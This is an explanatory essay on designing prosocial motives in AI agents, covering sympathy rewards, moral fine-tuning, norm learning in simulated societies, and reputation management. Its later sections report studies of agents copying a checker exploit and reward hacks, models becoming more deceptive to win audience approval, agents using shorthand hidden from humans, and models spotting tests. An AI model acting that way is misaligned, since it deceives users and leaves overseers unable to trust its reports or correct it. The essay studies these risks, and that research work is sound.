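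In their version of Cleanup, sympathetic agents that could see true rewards were the most productive group. They collected 1,530 apples, but the poorest agent got none, and the two poorest did 96 percent of the cleaning. Inequality-averse agents that estimated one another's rewards collected about 12 percent fewer apples, but each took about a fifth of them and did a fifth of the cleaning.

The formula for these agents also had to count each agent's likely future rewards, because an agent that has just cleaned looks poor even though apples are about to grow for it. When the formula counted only past rewards, agents with a strong dislike of being ahead stopped eating altogether, which made everyone perfectly equal. Counting future rewards solved this when everyone could see the whole map. When agents could see only their surroundings, it made inequality-averse groups collapse, because they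 reacted to inequalities that didn't exist. Sympathetic agents did better, provided that the designer left their rewards alone and used sympathy only to decide which of their actions to reinforce. Errors then added some noise to their learning but didn't make them react to such inequalities.

Agents that judge others by themselves can also miss differences in what others value. In one test, two of the five agents valued apples twice as much as the other three did, and those three couldn't detect this from their own preferences. No group gave the two a different share, not even the groups that saw true rewards. An AI that estimated human welfare from its own preferences would give people what it would want in their place.

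### Moral rewards for language models

Language models already have the concepts of fairness and betrayal, so a designer only has to reward them for acting on those concepts. *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) trained Gemma2-2b, a small model from Google, on the repeated prisoner's dilemma with rewards taken from moral philosophy. The deontological reward penalises the model for defecting against a partner who has cooperated, as the narrower form of guilt described above does. The utilitarian reward is the two players' combined payoff, which is sympathy with s = 1. Unlike the prompting experiments described earlier, this training changes the model's weights.

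Both rewards moved the model towards cooperation, and such training could also undo a previously learned selfish strategy. Some of what the model learned carried over to other games of the same kind. But the utilitarian model learned to cooperate always, even in a game where this reduced the total. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation always raises the combined payoff, so "raise the total" and "pick the cooperative move" earn the same reward throughout training. A designer can separate them by including games in which cooperating lowers the total.

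*MoralReason* (2025) argues that the carry-over to other games is weak evidence that the model learned a general principle, because training was long and the test games closely resembled the training game. Its own method rewards the model's written moral reasoning as well as its decisions. This worked for utilitarian and deontological targets but not for virtue ethics, which judges actions by the character they express and is harder to turn into a score.

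*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) uses training examples instead of a reward. It calculates the best choices under one formula for a selfish player and another for a moral player, then fine-tunes GPT-4o to imitate those choices. In the economic theory behind the moral formula, a player gives some weight κ to what it would earn if everyone acted as it does. In the game above, such a player cooperates when κ exceeds 1/3, whatever its partner does. Imitation gives a designer close control over the examples, but a model can copy the choices without doing the calculations behind them.

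*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) reviews earlier work which found that moral training can also leave a model open to exploitation. Based on the table, we would expect sympathy to have this effect. Guilt, which is narrower, avoids the problem by allowing retaliation, but an agent that feels only guilt has no reason to help anyone who can't cooperate first.

### Copying the brain's social circuits

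These formulas are crude compared with what people feel. In *Alignment via prosocial brain algorithms* (2022), the alignment researcher Cameron Berg proposes copying the brain's own mechanisms. He notes that many safety plans rely on a human to supervise the AI, and that few people would want the supervisor to be a psychopath. He infers that something in a good supervisor's brain makes them trustworthy. He wants to identify it using computational neuroscience, which fits mathematical models to behaviour and brain activity, and then build a refined version into an AI that learns by reward.

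One objection is that human morality is not good enough to copy. People are jealous and short-sighted, and their empathy is biased, as the psychologist Paul Bloom argues in *Against Empathy*. An agent with similarly biased empathy could do more harm than good. Suppose that through some act the agent loses 1, its partner gains 3 and an outsider loses 5. If the agent gives its partner's payoff a weight of s = ½ and ignores the outsider's, it counts the act as a gain of 0.5, although the three of them together lose 3. Giving the outsider's losses a weight of more than one tenth would stop the act. But the designer has to think of the outsider, because no formula includes outsiders automatically.

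Berg first answers that designers can copy altruism and leave out envy. He doubts that this goes far enough, because a capacity to love one's neighbour may bring with it a capacity to hate whoever kills the neighbour. He puts more weight on people's ability to criticise their own moral instincts, which the objection itself illustrates, and thinks this may be the most important thing to copy. That makes the project harder, because self-criticism draws on most of a person's knowledge and reasoning and so is unlikely to be a separate circuit that someone could isolate and transplant.

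Commenters on the essay thought Berg underrated experience, because a trusted adult has spent decades caring for others and being judged by them. Berg replied that young children and even chimpanzees help others without that history, and that a lifetime of social experience refines instincts that are already there. One critic answered that nobody would put a toddler in charge of an AI. The instincts may be necessary for the judgment a supervisor needs, but the example of young children doesn't show that instinct makes up most of that judgment.

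Steven Byrnes has gone furthest in suggesting how the instincts might work. In his account, the cortex and some other regions learn almost everything from experience, while inborn circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem supply the rewards. This makes sympathy hard to explain. News that a friend has failed an exam is painful, yet no inborn circuit can recognise an exam or that particular friend.

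His 2024 sketch proposes a solution that starts with inborn detectors for simple signs of other people, such as faces and voices. The learning part of the brain learns to predict when those detectors will fire, so thinking about an absent person produces a similar signal. Imagining the person's situation also produces a faint version of their feeling. When both signals are present, an inborn circuit converts them into pleasure or distress of one's own. Which one results depends on whether the brain has classed the person as a friend or an enemy, so a friend's pain is distressing but an enemy's can be enjoyable. When the imagined feeling is about oneself, the same mechanism makes it pleasant to be liked and admired.

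If the sketch is right, bias is part of how human sympathy works, because one circuit produces both compassion and spite. An engineer could in principle make an AI's version of the circuit treat everyone as a friend, but that would depart from the human design, and we have no example of an animal that evolved this way.

The desire for approval is useful because it can make honesty and keeping promises rewarding in themselves, which sympathy alone doesn't do. But it is also the easiest of these feelings to game. Suppose approval adds 2 to an AI's reward, really helping subtracts 1, and convincingly pretending to help subtracts 0.2. Pretending then earns 1.8, while helping earns 1. GPT-4o's flattery of the would-be prophet was a failure of this kind. Part of what keeps people from pretending is that they imagine observers, who are hard to deceive because they know whatever we know. A designer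 could try to reward an AI for the approval of such an inner observer, but the AI would then have an incentive to imagine a lenient one, much as people do when they choose friends who will excuse them.

A third proposal changes how a model represents itself and others. Soares thinks an AI may lack the link between modelling oneself and modelling others. Researchers at AE Studio, a technology company where Berg has also worked, try to create that link through training. They give a model pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they concern the model or someone else, compare the model's internal activity on each, and adjust the model to make the two more alike, which they call self-other overlap.

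In their main experiment, published in 2024, a burglar asks a language model which of two rooms to go to, and the model can protect a valuable object by sending him to the wrong one. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model misled the burglar about 74 percent of the time before training and 17 percent afterwards. This drop is promising, because an agent that plans to deceive people has to keep what it knows apart from what they believe. But it isn't evidence of concern for others, since a caring person might well lie to a burglar. The model may have become more honest, adopted the burglar's wishes as its own, or partly lost track of who wanted what. An agent needs to keep track of this, because it has to know which of two people is hungry in order to feed the right one.

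Self-other overlap has one advantage over a sympathetic reward, because it acts directly on what happens inside the model. A reward acts only on behaviour, so the agent may end up with any motive that produces the rewarded behaviour. McKee and colleagues' agents behaved somewhat more selfishly than their target angles specified, even though the angle was part of the reward they were learning to maximise. The gap could be worse in a more capable system. The y in the sympathy formula is a number measured by some instrument, such as a questionnaire, a camera or a model of human feelings, and an agent that learns to pursue the number has reason to interfere with the instrument. An overlap score has the same problem if training optimises it hard enough, because a model could learn to represent itself and others alike on the test sentences while keeping the distinction somewhere the score doesn't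 measure.

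## Letting agents learn norms in simulated societies

The formulas in the previous section require a designer to decide in advance how much an agent should care about fairness, guilt or other people's welfare. Children instead learn manners from the people around them, by finding out what wins approval and what gets them told off, and they soon start telling off other children. Some researchers want AI systems to acquire values similarly, by taking part in a real or simulated community that rewards some behaviour and punishes the rest.

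### Written rules and learned norms

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case for this approach in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. They define a sanction as any word or action that conveys approval or disapproval, and a norm as a behaviour that a community's customary pattern of sanctions encourages even among strangers. Nobody can write all such norms down. For example, people notice when someone stands too close, but they can't state the right distance as a rule. Norms also differ between settings, so swearing may be acceptable from an assistant for comedy writers but not from one for a kindergarten. Leibo and colleagues think a single standard for every setting would please nobody, so they would prefer a market of many AIs that communities adapt for themselves.

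They also object to the common view in alignment that people share a hidden objective an AI could discover and serve. They argue that misunderstanding explains only some of people's disagreements about values, and that societies survive because norms, courts and legislatures keep these disagreements from escalating. People feel breaches of customs peculiar to their own culture as strongly as breaches of principles that every culture accepts. A moral code limited to those shared principles would therefore leave out much of what people care about.

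An older worry about AI has also become less pressing. In 2016, safety researchers wondered how to make a cleaning robot throw away sweet wrappers but keep a stray phone, since nobody could list every such exception in a reward. A language model can already make this distinction, and a designer can tell it to behave as a human janitor would. This is a good argument against writing long lists of exceptions, but it supports giving plain instructions as much as it supports using simulated societies.

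The case for writing values down is strongest where a single mistake could do serious harm. Brennan and colleagues' agent learns to follow a rule of conduct about as often as people reward it for doing so. If people reward following the rule in 99 of 100 conflicts between the rule and the agent's task, the agent will still break it about once in a hundred. That may be fine for a rule of etiquette but not for a rule against leaking medical records. Brennan and colleagues treat a prohibition as an extremely strong starting belief. Suppose an agent starts out as if it had already met 10,000 conflicts in which following the rule was right. After 100 more in which only the task was rewarded, it would still follow the rule 99 percent of the time. A prohibition is equivalent to starting with infinitely many such conflicts, so experience can't weaken it, even if the designer was wrong to include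 it.

People can also read a written rule, argue about it and hold a developer to it, whereas they have to infer a learned norm from behaviour. Still, written rules are rarely enough. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) argues that agents will often have to learn what the rules are and how they work in practice. For example, a newcomer can't tell from a posted speed limit how fast people drive or when the police stop them.

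The two approaches therefore suit different values. Leibo and colleagues' argument is persuasive for manners, humour and the division of chores, where communities differ and mistakes can usually be repaired. They also apply it to preventing AI from killing everyone, arguing that people disagree about how much money and effort this deserves. But those people can still agree that AI must not kill everyone. A designer could write down a few such prohibitions and let the agent learn the rest.

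### How a norm forms

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulation in which agents develop norms that no designer chose. The agents move around a grid, gather food and can zap any agent within range. One zap freezes the target for 25 steps. A second zap soon afterwards removes the target for another 25 steps and deducts 10 points from its score.

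At first the agents act more or less at random. They zap one another for various reasons, such as to drive rivals away from food. By chance, some kinds of behaviour draw slightly more zaps than others.

Whenever one agent has another within zapping range, a public record stores what the first agent saw and whether it zapped the other. Each agent uses this record to train a classifier, a neural network that estimates from a scene the probability ψ that the group would disapprove. Training minimises an error of −log ψ for each zap and −log(1 − ψ) for each time an agent could have zapped but didn't, so confident mistakes add the most to the error.

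Agents now have a way to predict disapproval but no reason to express it, since punishing a stranger takes time that they could spend eating. Vinitsky and colleagues supply the reason by adding a term to the reward:

- +α for zapping when ψ is at least 0.5,
- −β for zapping when ψ is below 0.5,
- 0 for not zapping.

In the main experiments β was twice α, so agents join in punishing whatever the group already tends to punish. This turns a slight accidental pattern into a strong one.

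Agents come to comply through ordinary learning. If an agent gains g points by breaking the norm and loses F points when punished, complying is better once the chance of punishment exceeds g/F. For a gain of 2 and a punishment of 10, that threshold is one in five. When most agents comply, the few that don't stand out, so enforcement takes little effort, and compliance remains worthwhile as long as enforcement continues. The agents work out for themselves what the norm is, but the designer gives them the motive to enforce it.

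Vinitsky and colleagues tested this in two games where agents had to agree on what to do as well as share the work. In the first, agents could replant berries in red, green or blue, and each colour grew faster the more of it there was. Half the agents got twice as much reward from red berries as from other colours, and the other half got twice as much from green. Everyone gained if the group settled on one colour, but each agent preferred eating to planting. An agent took on the colour it had last planted and could turn grey after eating, so the others could recognise free-riders. The second game was a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution, in which apples grew only if the agents concentrated on removing one kind.

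Groups with the classifier did better in both games than groups of ordinary learners, even after counting their losses from being punished. In the berry game, the leading colour came to fill more than half the patches on average over 20 runs. Agents with the classifier zapped about as much as the ordinary learners in the berry game and more in the cleaning game, so the improvement must have come from a change in whom they zapped.

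Two further tests in the cleaning game show that the process is easily disrupted. When agents learned only from sanctions they had seen themselves, they did better than ordinary learners but worse than agents with a public record. When the classifier kept learning throughout training instead of stopping at a fixed point, the group's reward rose sharply and then fell. This may be because once a behaviour had nearly disappeared, the classifier had no fresh examples of it and stopped predicting the group's disapproval.

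Some groups in the berry game settled on blue, which no agent preferred. If they had grown as many red berries instead, half the agents would have earned twice as much per berry and the rest would have lost nothing. But once the agents started punishing those who didn't plant blue, no agent could profit by being the only one to stop planting it.

### Rules with no purpose

Following a norm can benefit people who don't know what it is for. In some Latin American communities, cooks add ash to maize when they prepare it. The ash helps the body absorb niacin and so prevents pellagra, a disease that can be fatal, but the cooks generally say they do it because it is tradition.

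In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), agents faced a similar problem. Groups of 12 learned to forage, eight at a time, among 24 kinds of berry worth 4 points each. One kind was poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent ate it, the poison reduced the value of every further berry to 1 point. By then the agent had eaten so many other berries that it could hardly tell which kind had poisoned it.

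Some groups had a taboo on the poisonous berry. Any agent that ate one was marked with a new colour that the others could see. Firing a punishing beam took 20 points from the shooter and 35 from its target, but the shooter received 35 if the target was marked, for a net gain of 15. Other groups had a second taboo, on a harmless berry, which worked the same way.

Groups without a taboo never learned to avoid the poison. Groups with the useful taboo avoided it better, and groups that also had the pointless one did better still. Late in training, the groups with both taboos ate fewer forbidden berries in total, even though twice as many kinds were forbidden. They also kept punishing accurately, whereas some groups with a single taboo went back to zapping agents that had done nothing wrong. This is probably because more violations early on gave agents more practice at enforcing rules, and both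 rules required the same skill.

The pointless taboo increased the group's total reward only in the middle of training. The group lost 20 points whenever an agent punished a violator and 55 whenever it punished an innocent one. The program set which berries were forbidden, so the agents learned to enforce and obey rules but didn't invent any.

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* had earlier found another use for silly rules. In its simulations, members of a group sometimes came to believe, wrongly, that few others would punish offenders. When this happened, groups with many silly rules that were little burden to follow kept more of their members and were less likely to collapse. Minor rules come up often, so people have many chances to see whether their neighbours still enforce rules. An AI that ignored a community's pointless customs might therefore weaken confidence in its important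 ones.

### Conventions among language models

Language models already know many human norms, but they can also develop new conventions among themselves. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of a model play a naming game. At each step, two random agents each chose one of ten letters. They gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five encounters and wasn't told it belonged to a larger group. For three of the four models tested, the group had settled on a single letter by the 15th round of play across the whole population. Groups of up to 200 also reached agreement.

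Some letters won far more often than others, and not always because individual agents preferred them. Ashery and colleagues traced how this happened in Llama 3.1 70B when the only choices were Q and M. With no memory, agents chose M 50.8 percent of the time, indistinguishable from chance, so testing a single agent this way would have revealed no bias. After one encounter the population was still evenly divided. But agents reacted differently to mirror-image experiences. Those that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85 percent of the time, while those with the opposite history went back to Q only 45 percent of the time. By the third encounter M had a clear lead, which then grew because agents who chose M succeeded more often.

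Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used the rival letter, to see how many it took to overturn an established convention. Similar experiments with people suggest it takes about 25 percent of the group. With the models, it ranged from 2 percent, or one agent in 48, to 67 percent, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. Some populations of Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker letter even without the added agents.

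Critics suggested that the models might only be repeating descriptions of such experiments from their training data, and called it trivial that an agent sticks with a word that worked. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) points out that this overlooks the collective biases that emerged among initially unbiased agents and the small minorities that overturned conventions. This answers the charge of triviality well. But both players in the naming game gain whenever they match, so while the experiment shows how easily models can come to share a habit, it doesn't show that they would follow a norm that required a sacrifice.

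### Learning from a simulated audience

Ashery and colleagues didn't train the models, so the conventions lasted only as long as the agents' memories. In 2023, Liu and colleagues proposed turning simulated social interactions into training data. According to the survey *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (2024), their method, Stable Alignment, is modelled on the way people learn norms and reach agreement by discussing social issues. The designer collects examples from language model agents interacting in a simulated society, then trains a model on them in three stages, called imitation, self-criticism and realignment. Wang and colleagues later extended the idea to longer conversations in which characters with different social roles pursue goals.

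MATRIX, from *Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-based Social Scene Simulation* (2024), needs only one model. Given a user's request, the model plays everyone the answer might affect, as well as a moderator who keeps the scene in order and summarises what happened. The summary then guides the model's answer. For instance, if someone asked for help with a practical joke, the model could act out the victim's reaction before replying. The researchers contrast this with earlier methods that gave models predefined human rules, and believe that simulation produces a more empathetic understanding of human values.

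Both methods are cheap because nobody has to be paid to judge each answer. But the community then consists of language models, so a model can learn only from judgments produced by other models or by its own role-play. In Pires and colleagues' experiments, nearly all the models judged the same act differently depending on the gender and culture suggested by the names involved. A simulated society of such models could teach that bias as a norm. A MATRIX scene is more useful for bringing in a victim the model's answer had left out than for deciding how much that victim's objection should count.

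### A cheat and its opponents among 100 agents

In September 2026, Google DeepMind described an experiment in which agents had a rule to follow and an easy way around it. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the researchers asked 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical statements in Lean, a programming language that can check proofs. The agents could post on a message board, message each other privately and use a shared library of accepted proofs. The researchers told them not to cheat.

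The agents had solved 37 of the problems when one of them found a flaw in the automatic checks that let it turn a hard statement into a trivial one. Its submissions entered the library, where other agents could study them. Within 27 minutes, the agents had used the same trick to get solutions accepted for the remaining 34 problems. About 9 percent of the agents cheated from the outset, and 5 percent began cheating after first following the rules. The reward system encouraged cheating because the first accepted submission closed a problem for everyone else, even if an honest agent was still working on it.

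Another 24 percent became whistleblowers without being asked, and the remaining 62 percent never noticed the trick. One agent found the fraudulent code after losing a difficult problem, warned others privately, filed bug reports and stopped work until someone restored the system's integrity. Another confirmed the flaw independently and raised it on the public board. Several proposed checking what each submission had proved against the original problem. But the whistleblowers couldn't remove a false proof, reopen a problem or penalise a cheat, and nobody was monitoring their complaints in real time.

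DeepMind's *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* is a case study and not a benchmark, as The Next Web stresses in *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. It therefore can't establish how often whistleblowers would outnumber cheats, or why some agents cheated while others blew the whistle.

Controlled experiments show the causes more clearly. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test. It could pass the test only by cheating, but it could also submit correct code that failed or report the fault. In the main experiments, which used the model GPT-5.6 Luna, 7 percent of agents cheated when working alone, compared with 94 percent when a shared record showed a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted".

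The label had a large effect. Copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when the label came with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents that saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat signals what the group permits. It also shows agents how to cheat, which may explain why they copied rejected cheats too.

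Warnings from honest agents helped most when the cheat had not yet been marked as accepted. After a warning, 20 percent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 percent copied one marked as accepted. In networks of 256 agents with unlabelled submissions, 30 percent were cheating after three rounds if the honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12 percent if they posted warnings. The silent honest agents were still submitting correct code, so their example alone was weak protection.

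Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another experiment in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a good result in one setting may not hold in another.

The bad norm persisted within a conversation. Agents were given a fresh problem with an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 percent. The models' weights never changed, so ending the conversation removed most of the effect. But if a developer trained the next model on transcripts of that work, the habit could become permanent.

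### Why enforcement doesn't guarantee good norms

Punishment can make agents follow a norm even if it benefits no one, as the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson suggested in the title of their 1992 paper, "Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups". An agent complies when the chance of punishment exceeds g/F, the gain from breaking the norm divided by the penalty, and this ratio doesn't depend on whether the norm is useful. In Köster and colleagues' game, eating a harmless taboo berry earned 4 points and being punished took away 35, so avoiding the berry was worthwhile once the chance of punishment passed 11 percent.

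Human societies have the same problem. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that people once thought slavery appropriate, and they cite research showing that women volunteer for, and agree to do, necessary work that brings little reward more often than men do. An agent that learned what such a community approves of would learn to give this work to women. Brennan and colleagues conclude more generally that a badly designed or manipulated environment can socialise an agent as effectively as a good one.

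A society of AIs poses another danger, because its members may not notice or mind what harms people. In their record, Vinitsky and colleagues count an agent as approving whenever it could punish but doesn't. Suppose agents save time by writing to one another in a shorthand that people can't read. This harms no agent, so none punishes it, and the classifier learns that the group approves. The record doesn't include the people who can no longer supervise the agents.

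Something like this may already have happened in a simulation by the startup Emergence. Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, reports the company's claim that agents gave in to social pressure, developed language that human observers found hard to understand and tried to conceal what they were doing. Emergence's own findings come from a 16-day trial in which it deliberately introduced crises, so they are weak evidence of what agents usually do. Researchers need separate tests to learn whether agents that cooperate well with one another go on to favour AIs over people.

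### Choosing the members, the judges and the checks

A designer can't choose a norm just by adding enforcement, but can influence which norms are likely to form. As in other multi-agent training, the society has to include the people affected by the agents' work, but here those people must also be able to sanction. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that people could do this through the same channel as the agents, much as human drivers and self-driving cars could honk at each other.

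Human sanctions also need enough weight. People act slowly, so agents will produce most of the record. Suppose people object to a behaviour 10 times while agents let it pass 990 times. A classifier that counts every entry equally will estimate a 1 percent chance of disapproval. The designer would have to count each human objection 99 times to raise the prediction to one half, the point at which agents start to punish. For serious harms, a written prohibition would be more reliable than such reweighting.

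If agents do some of the judging, they shouldn't all be copies of the model they judge. When one copy of a model goes wrong, others are likely to go wrong in the same way, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. It recommends that monitors always be different models, ideally from different families.

Judges also need some power to act. The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* reports that the DeepMind researchers propose graduated sanctions and rules for collective decisions. They also recommend open, monitored channels, because agents without legitimate ways to communicate may create hidden ones. Letting agents decide collectively brings back the danger that they will choose norms that suit themselves. It would be safer to let judges suspend a suspicious submission until a person has looked at it. Vaid's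 results suggest that suspended work should also be removed from the shared record, because many agents will copy a cheat even when they can see that a reviewer has rejected it.

The designer then has to find out which norms the agents have learned. This requires running the society many times, because Vinitsky and colleagues' groups settled on different colours from the same rules. It also requires testing the agents together, because Ashery and colleagues' individually unbiased agents became biased as a group. The tests should use cases that people have already judged, including some where the agents gain and an outsider loses, and some where nobody in the society has a reason to complain.

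A classifier like Vinitsky and colleagues' makes this easier, because testers can show it a scene and see whether it predicts disapproval. They should compare its predictions with the judgments of the people who would be worse off, as well as with the majority's. In a community that gives women the dull jobs, an agent could closely match the average judgment and still be wrong about what the women doing those jobs think.

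## Telling concern for others from reputation management

An agent that has learned what its community approves of may behave that way only where the community can see it. This is reputation management, which means behaving well only as far as is needed to be judged well. In most of the training environments described so far, it earns as much reward as real concern for others, so a designer who sees agents cooperating can't tell which one training has produced.

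### When looking cooperative is enough

Suppose that an agent loses 1 point when it cooperates, and that anyone who sees it defect will make it lose 5. If the chance of being seen is q, the agent loses 5q points on average when it defects. An agent that cares only about its own score will cooperate when 5q is more than 1, which means q is more than 0.2.

Concern for reputation alone can make an agent cooperate even when nobody is watching, if it can't tell when it is being watched. Suppose others watch 30 percent of its encounters, and cooperating lowers its payoff by 1 each time. An agent that can't tell which encounters are watched will always cooperate, because defecting would lower its payoff by 1.5 on average. An agent that can tell will cooperate only in the watched 30 percent, which lowers its payoff by an average of 0.3 per encounter. Observers see a perfect record in both cases.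 The ability to spot an observer is worth 0.7 per encounter, so selection based on observers' judgement will favour it.

Concern for others changes the calculation. An agent with the sympathy described earlier, which gives its partner's payoff a weight of s, cooperates as long as

c < s·b + q·F,

where F is what the agent loses if someone sees it defect. With b = 3 and F = 5, the highest cost that each kind of agent will accept is:

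| Chance of being seen | Calculating agent (s = 0) | Caring agent (s = ½) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 6.5 |

When the cost is 1 and someone is certain to see, both agents cooperate. When nobody can see, only the caring one does.

### Competing to be chosen

Partner choice can push generosity beyond what reciprocity alone would require. When individuals compete to be chosen, those who give a little more than their rivals get the best partners, so giving rises over the generations. Geoffroy, Baumard and André, in *Why cooperation is not running away*, call this competitive altruism and ask what level of cooperation it should lead to. Nesse (2016), in *Social selection is a powerful explanation for prosociality*, thinks choosing social partners could have a runaway effect like that of sexual selection, which produces extreme traits that attract mates. Nesse also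 thinks social selection explains human cooperation better than competition between cultural groups does. *Runaway Social Selection in Human Evolution* describes one way a runaway effect could arise, in which a trait and the preference for it strengthen each other across generations.

But people can choose partners only by what they see. A forager can see how much meat a companion shares, but not whether the companion would stay if the forager fell ill. Sincere feeling may be a good way to win trust, as the envelope game suggested, but a good imitation of it may work too.

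Deception is common in nature. The killdeer, a North American bird, pretends to be injured to lead predators away from its nest, and some flowers attract pollinators by looking like female insects. Hendrycks points out that stable populations often include a mix of deceivers and honest individuals. People have learned to watch for signs of lying such as a higher-pitched voice, vague wording and fidgeting, but this hasn't eliminated liars.

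Hendrycks draws on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argues that aggression and deceit have survived thousands of generations of punishment because many people with these tendencies restrain themselves whenever they might be caught. Boehm also thinks the conscience evolved to keep people from doing things that others would punish. Yet a conscience can make someone return money that nobody has missed. Punishment may therefore have produced both people who are honest in private and people who only seem honest.

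### Whether people behave better when watched

Many experiments, like Milinski's, have found that people are more generous when others can see what they do. Psychologists have also tested whether a picture of eyes is enough. *No evidence that a range of artificial monitoring cues influence online donations* describes an early study in a university tea room, where people paid more into an honesty box when the picture above it showed eyes instead of flowers. According to *Do Images of ‘Watching Eyes’ Induce Behaviour That Is More Pro-Social*, thieves on one campus stole fewer bicycles where there were pictures of eyes.

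People who respond to a picture of eyes are probably not calculating their chances of getting caught, because a picture can't be used to find out what they did. One explanation is that evolution gave people an automatic response to signs of an observer. An AI might similarly learn to react to signs of a test without working out what it would lose by failing.

But the evidence for the effect of eyes is mixed. The online donation study found no effect from several kinds of cue. In *No effect of ‘watching eyes’*, 355 people played the dictator game, in which one player decides how much money to give another, who has no say. Neither pictures of eyes nor a real audience made them give more, although those with an audience felt more observed. The sample should have been large enough to detect an effect of the size an earlier study had reported.

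*Watching eyes do not stop dogs stealing food* cites a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, which found that pictures of eyes reliably reduce antisocial behaviour. They may discourage bad acts more effectively than they encourage good ones. The effect seems to depend on whether people notice the eyes and whether being watched could have real consequences. *Imagined eye cue increased altruistic behavior toward charity instead of stranger* reports that people who imagined being watched gave more to a charity but not to a stranger, so the effect may also depend on who benefits.

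Anyone testing an AI should therefore expect observation to change its behavior in some situations but not in others. When observation makes no difference to how people behave, they may be generous even in private or selfish even in public. A tester needs to know both how much an agent cooperates when unobserved and how much more it cooperates when observed.

### Models that compete for an audience

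El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from politicians' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They wrote two versions of each message, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 customers, voters or users who commented on the versions and chose between them. Training made the models more likely to write messages like the winning ones, and one method also taught them to predict the audience's comments.

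El and Zou then had GPT-4o check new messages for claims that the source material didn't support. The results for the method that used the audience's comments were:

| Task | Model | Contests won against its untrained version | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
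| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, although the prompts told the models to be truthful. One trained model wrote that a watch case was silicone when the product description didn't specify the material. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article said at least 78. Populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour also increased in both models.

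These changes are mostly small. The paper's headline figure, a 188.6 percent increase in disinformation, comes from Qwen's social media posts, where about three more posts in every hundred were deceptive. In sales, Qwen made roughly 13 misleading pitches in 1,024 instead of 9, and it hardly won more often as a result. Llama became more popular on social media while deceiving less. When El and Zou described the audience by age, education and income instead of by biography, misleading sales pitches and populism still increased, but disinformation in elections didn't change on average.

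The experiment still clearly shows selection by judges who see the message and not the facts. Training did not penalize false claims, so it could preserve any that made a message more appealing. El and Zou suggest that real users might punish invented claims because they can check them. But real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions, choosing them in 56 percent of 925 comparisons. This shows that the model had learned to persuade people, but not that deception persuaded them, since few of its pitches were misleading. Companies whose users prefer flattery put their products under similar pressure.

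Agents that revise their own strategies can also become more deceptive. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents running on six models bid for contracts. The client saw only the bidders' claims, while an auditor also saw their real abilities. When the instructions didn't mention deception, 84 to 94 percent of single proposals, depending on the model, already contained a falsehood. The agents could then study one session and rewrite their instructions. In the version that allowed deception, Qwen's share of wins rose from 12 to 56 percent, and its bids contained more false claims.

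Ying and colleagues conclude that deception is evolutionarily stable, meaning that other strategies can't displace it once it is common, but one round of revision can't establish that. In addition, GPT-4o played both the client and the auditor, so the agents may have learned what appeals to that particular model.

### Models that recognise a test

A safety test is an observed encounter, and language models are getting better at recognising such tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 records of AI conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use. It measured how often a model rated a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, where guessing would give 50 percent. The models scored between 76 and 89 percent, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. But the study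 asked the models directly, so the scores don't show whether a model considers that it might be in a test without being asked, or acts on that.

Studies of how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour have had mixed results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) summarises evidence that models often behave more safely when they mention being tested, and that changing how strongly a model represents the situation as a test can change its behaviour. The size and direction of the change differ between models, though, and another group found small effects at most when it inserted or removed remarks about being tested in models' written reasoning.

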